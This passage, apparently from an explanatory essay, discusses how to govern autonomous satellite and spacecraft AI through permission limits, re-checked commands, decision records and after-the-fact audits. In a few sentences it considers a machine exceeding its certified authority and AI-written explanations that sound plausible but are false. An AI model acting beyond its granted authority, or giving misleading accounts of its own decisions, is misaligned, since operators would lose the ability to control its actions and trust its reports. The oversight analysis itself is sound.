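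The register could have helped the Chinese controllers who didn't know what a Starlink satellite would do next. It would work less well for military satellites, whose owners have the most to lose from publishing their rules. A rival could also use the published rules to work out exactly how to provoke a response. Bernal Allende has a commercial interest, since his proposed register shares its name with his consultancy. He thinks willing countries and companies should start without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. That is realistic, but it would leave out the operators that others most distrust.

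According to Eurasia Review, the limits for a single mission might specify where the spacecraft may go, what kinds of action it may take, how much fuel or power it must keep in reserve, which decisions need new approval, and when the permissions expire. For instance, a rover that lost track of its position could resume its route once it had worked out where it was, but it couldn't enter terrain that nobody had checked for hazards.

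Human commands need checking as well. While a spacecraft is out of contact, it may use fuel, change its settings or move, so a command that was correct when an engineer sent it could be dangerous by the time it arrives. The spacecraft and ground control should therefore compare records before the spacecraft carries out any important new command.

Ordinary logs are often too thin for a later audit. They show what a system did but rarely which alternatives it considered or what gave it the authority to act. *Decisions without deciders* calls for three records:

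- what the system observed, and how confident it was
- the options it had, and the score it gave each one
- the version of the model in use at the time

For the 15% alarm, these records would let an investigator tell whether the satellite had bad data, used the wrong costs or ran a faulty version of the software. An explanation that another AI wrote afterwards would be a poor substitute, because it might be plausible but false. The essay recommends that the Pentagon require such records in its contracts and test them before accepting a system. In support, it says that Europe's record-keeping duties for high-risk AI took full effect in August 2026, but the EU had already postponed them.

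Collecting the records is harder in orbit than on the ground. Mondaq's *When Satellites Think For Themselves* asks how to verify that a computer was following the rules when no inspector can reach it. If a satellite breaks up in a collision, its log is lost unless it has already sent a copy. Investigators could compare a surviving log with independent tracking data, which would show whether the satellite moved but not why.

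### Situations nobody foresaw

People can write limits only for situations they have imagined. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout followed their settings, but the engineers who chose those settings hadn't allowed for the conditions that day. A satellite with perfectly enforced permissions could fail in the same way. Bernal Allende's proposed audit would check whether a decision was among the best the system's design permitted, given the information it had. A machine with bad limits could pass that test, so an audit would have to examine the limits too.

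Narrow limits also have drawbacks. A spacecraft might miss a brief geological event because nobody had authorised it to use its instruments that way. Bernal Allende would also make operators liable when a machine exceeded its certified authority, even if the result was beneficial. That would discourage reckless improvisation, but operators might then prefer a machine that let a satellite fail to one that saved it by exceeding its authority.

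One reply is that people don't have to foresee every cause of an alarm if they limit what the AI can do in response. They can allow it to put a satellite into safe mode after a fault they have never heard of, because they know roughly what safe mode does. This works less well for a burn near another satellite, because the effects of the burn depend on whose satellites are nearby and how those operators interpret it.

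Audits also come only after the harm. They can assign blame, support a claim for compensation and correct the rule for next time. How soon they can correct it depends on how often the machine uses it. If a faulty rule causes one bad manoeuvre in every 1,000, a fleet that makes 1,000 manoeuvres a day will probably reveal the fault within a few days, while a satellite that uses the rule once a year might take centuries. If an interceptor destroyed a crewed rocket, an audit might prevent a second mistake, but only after the crew had died.
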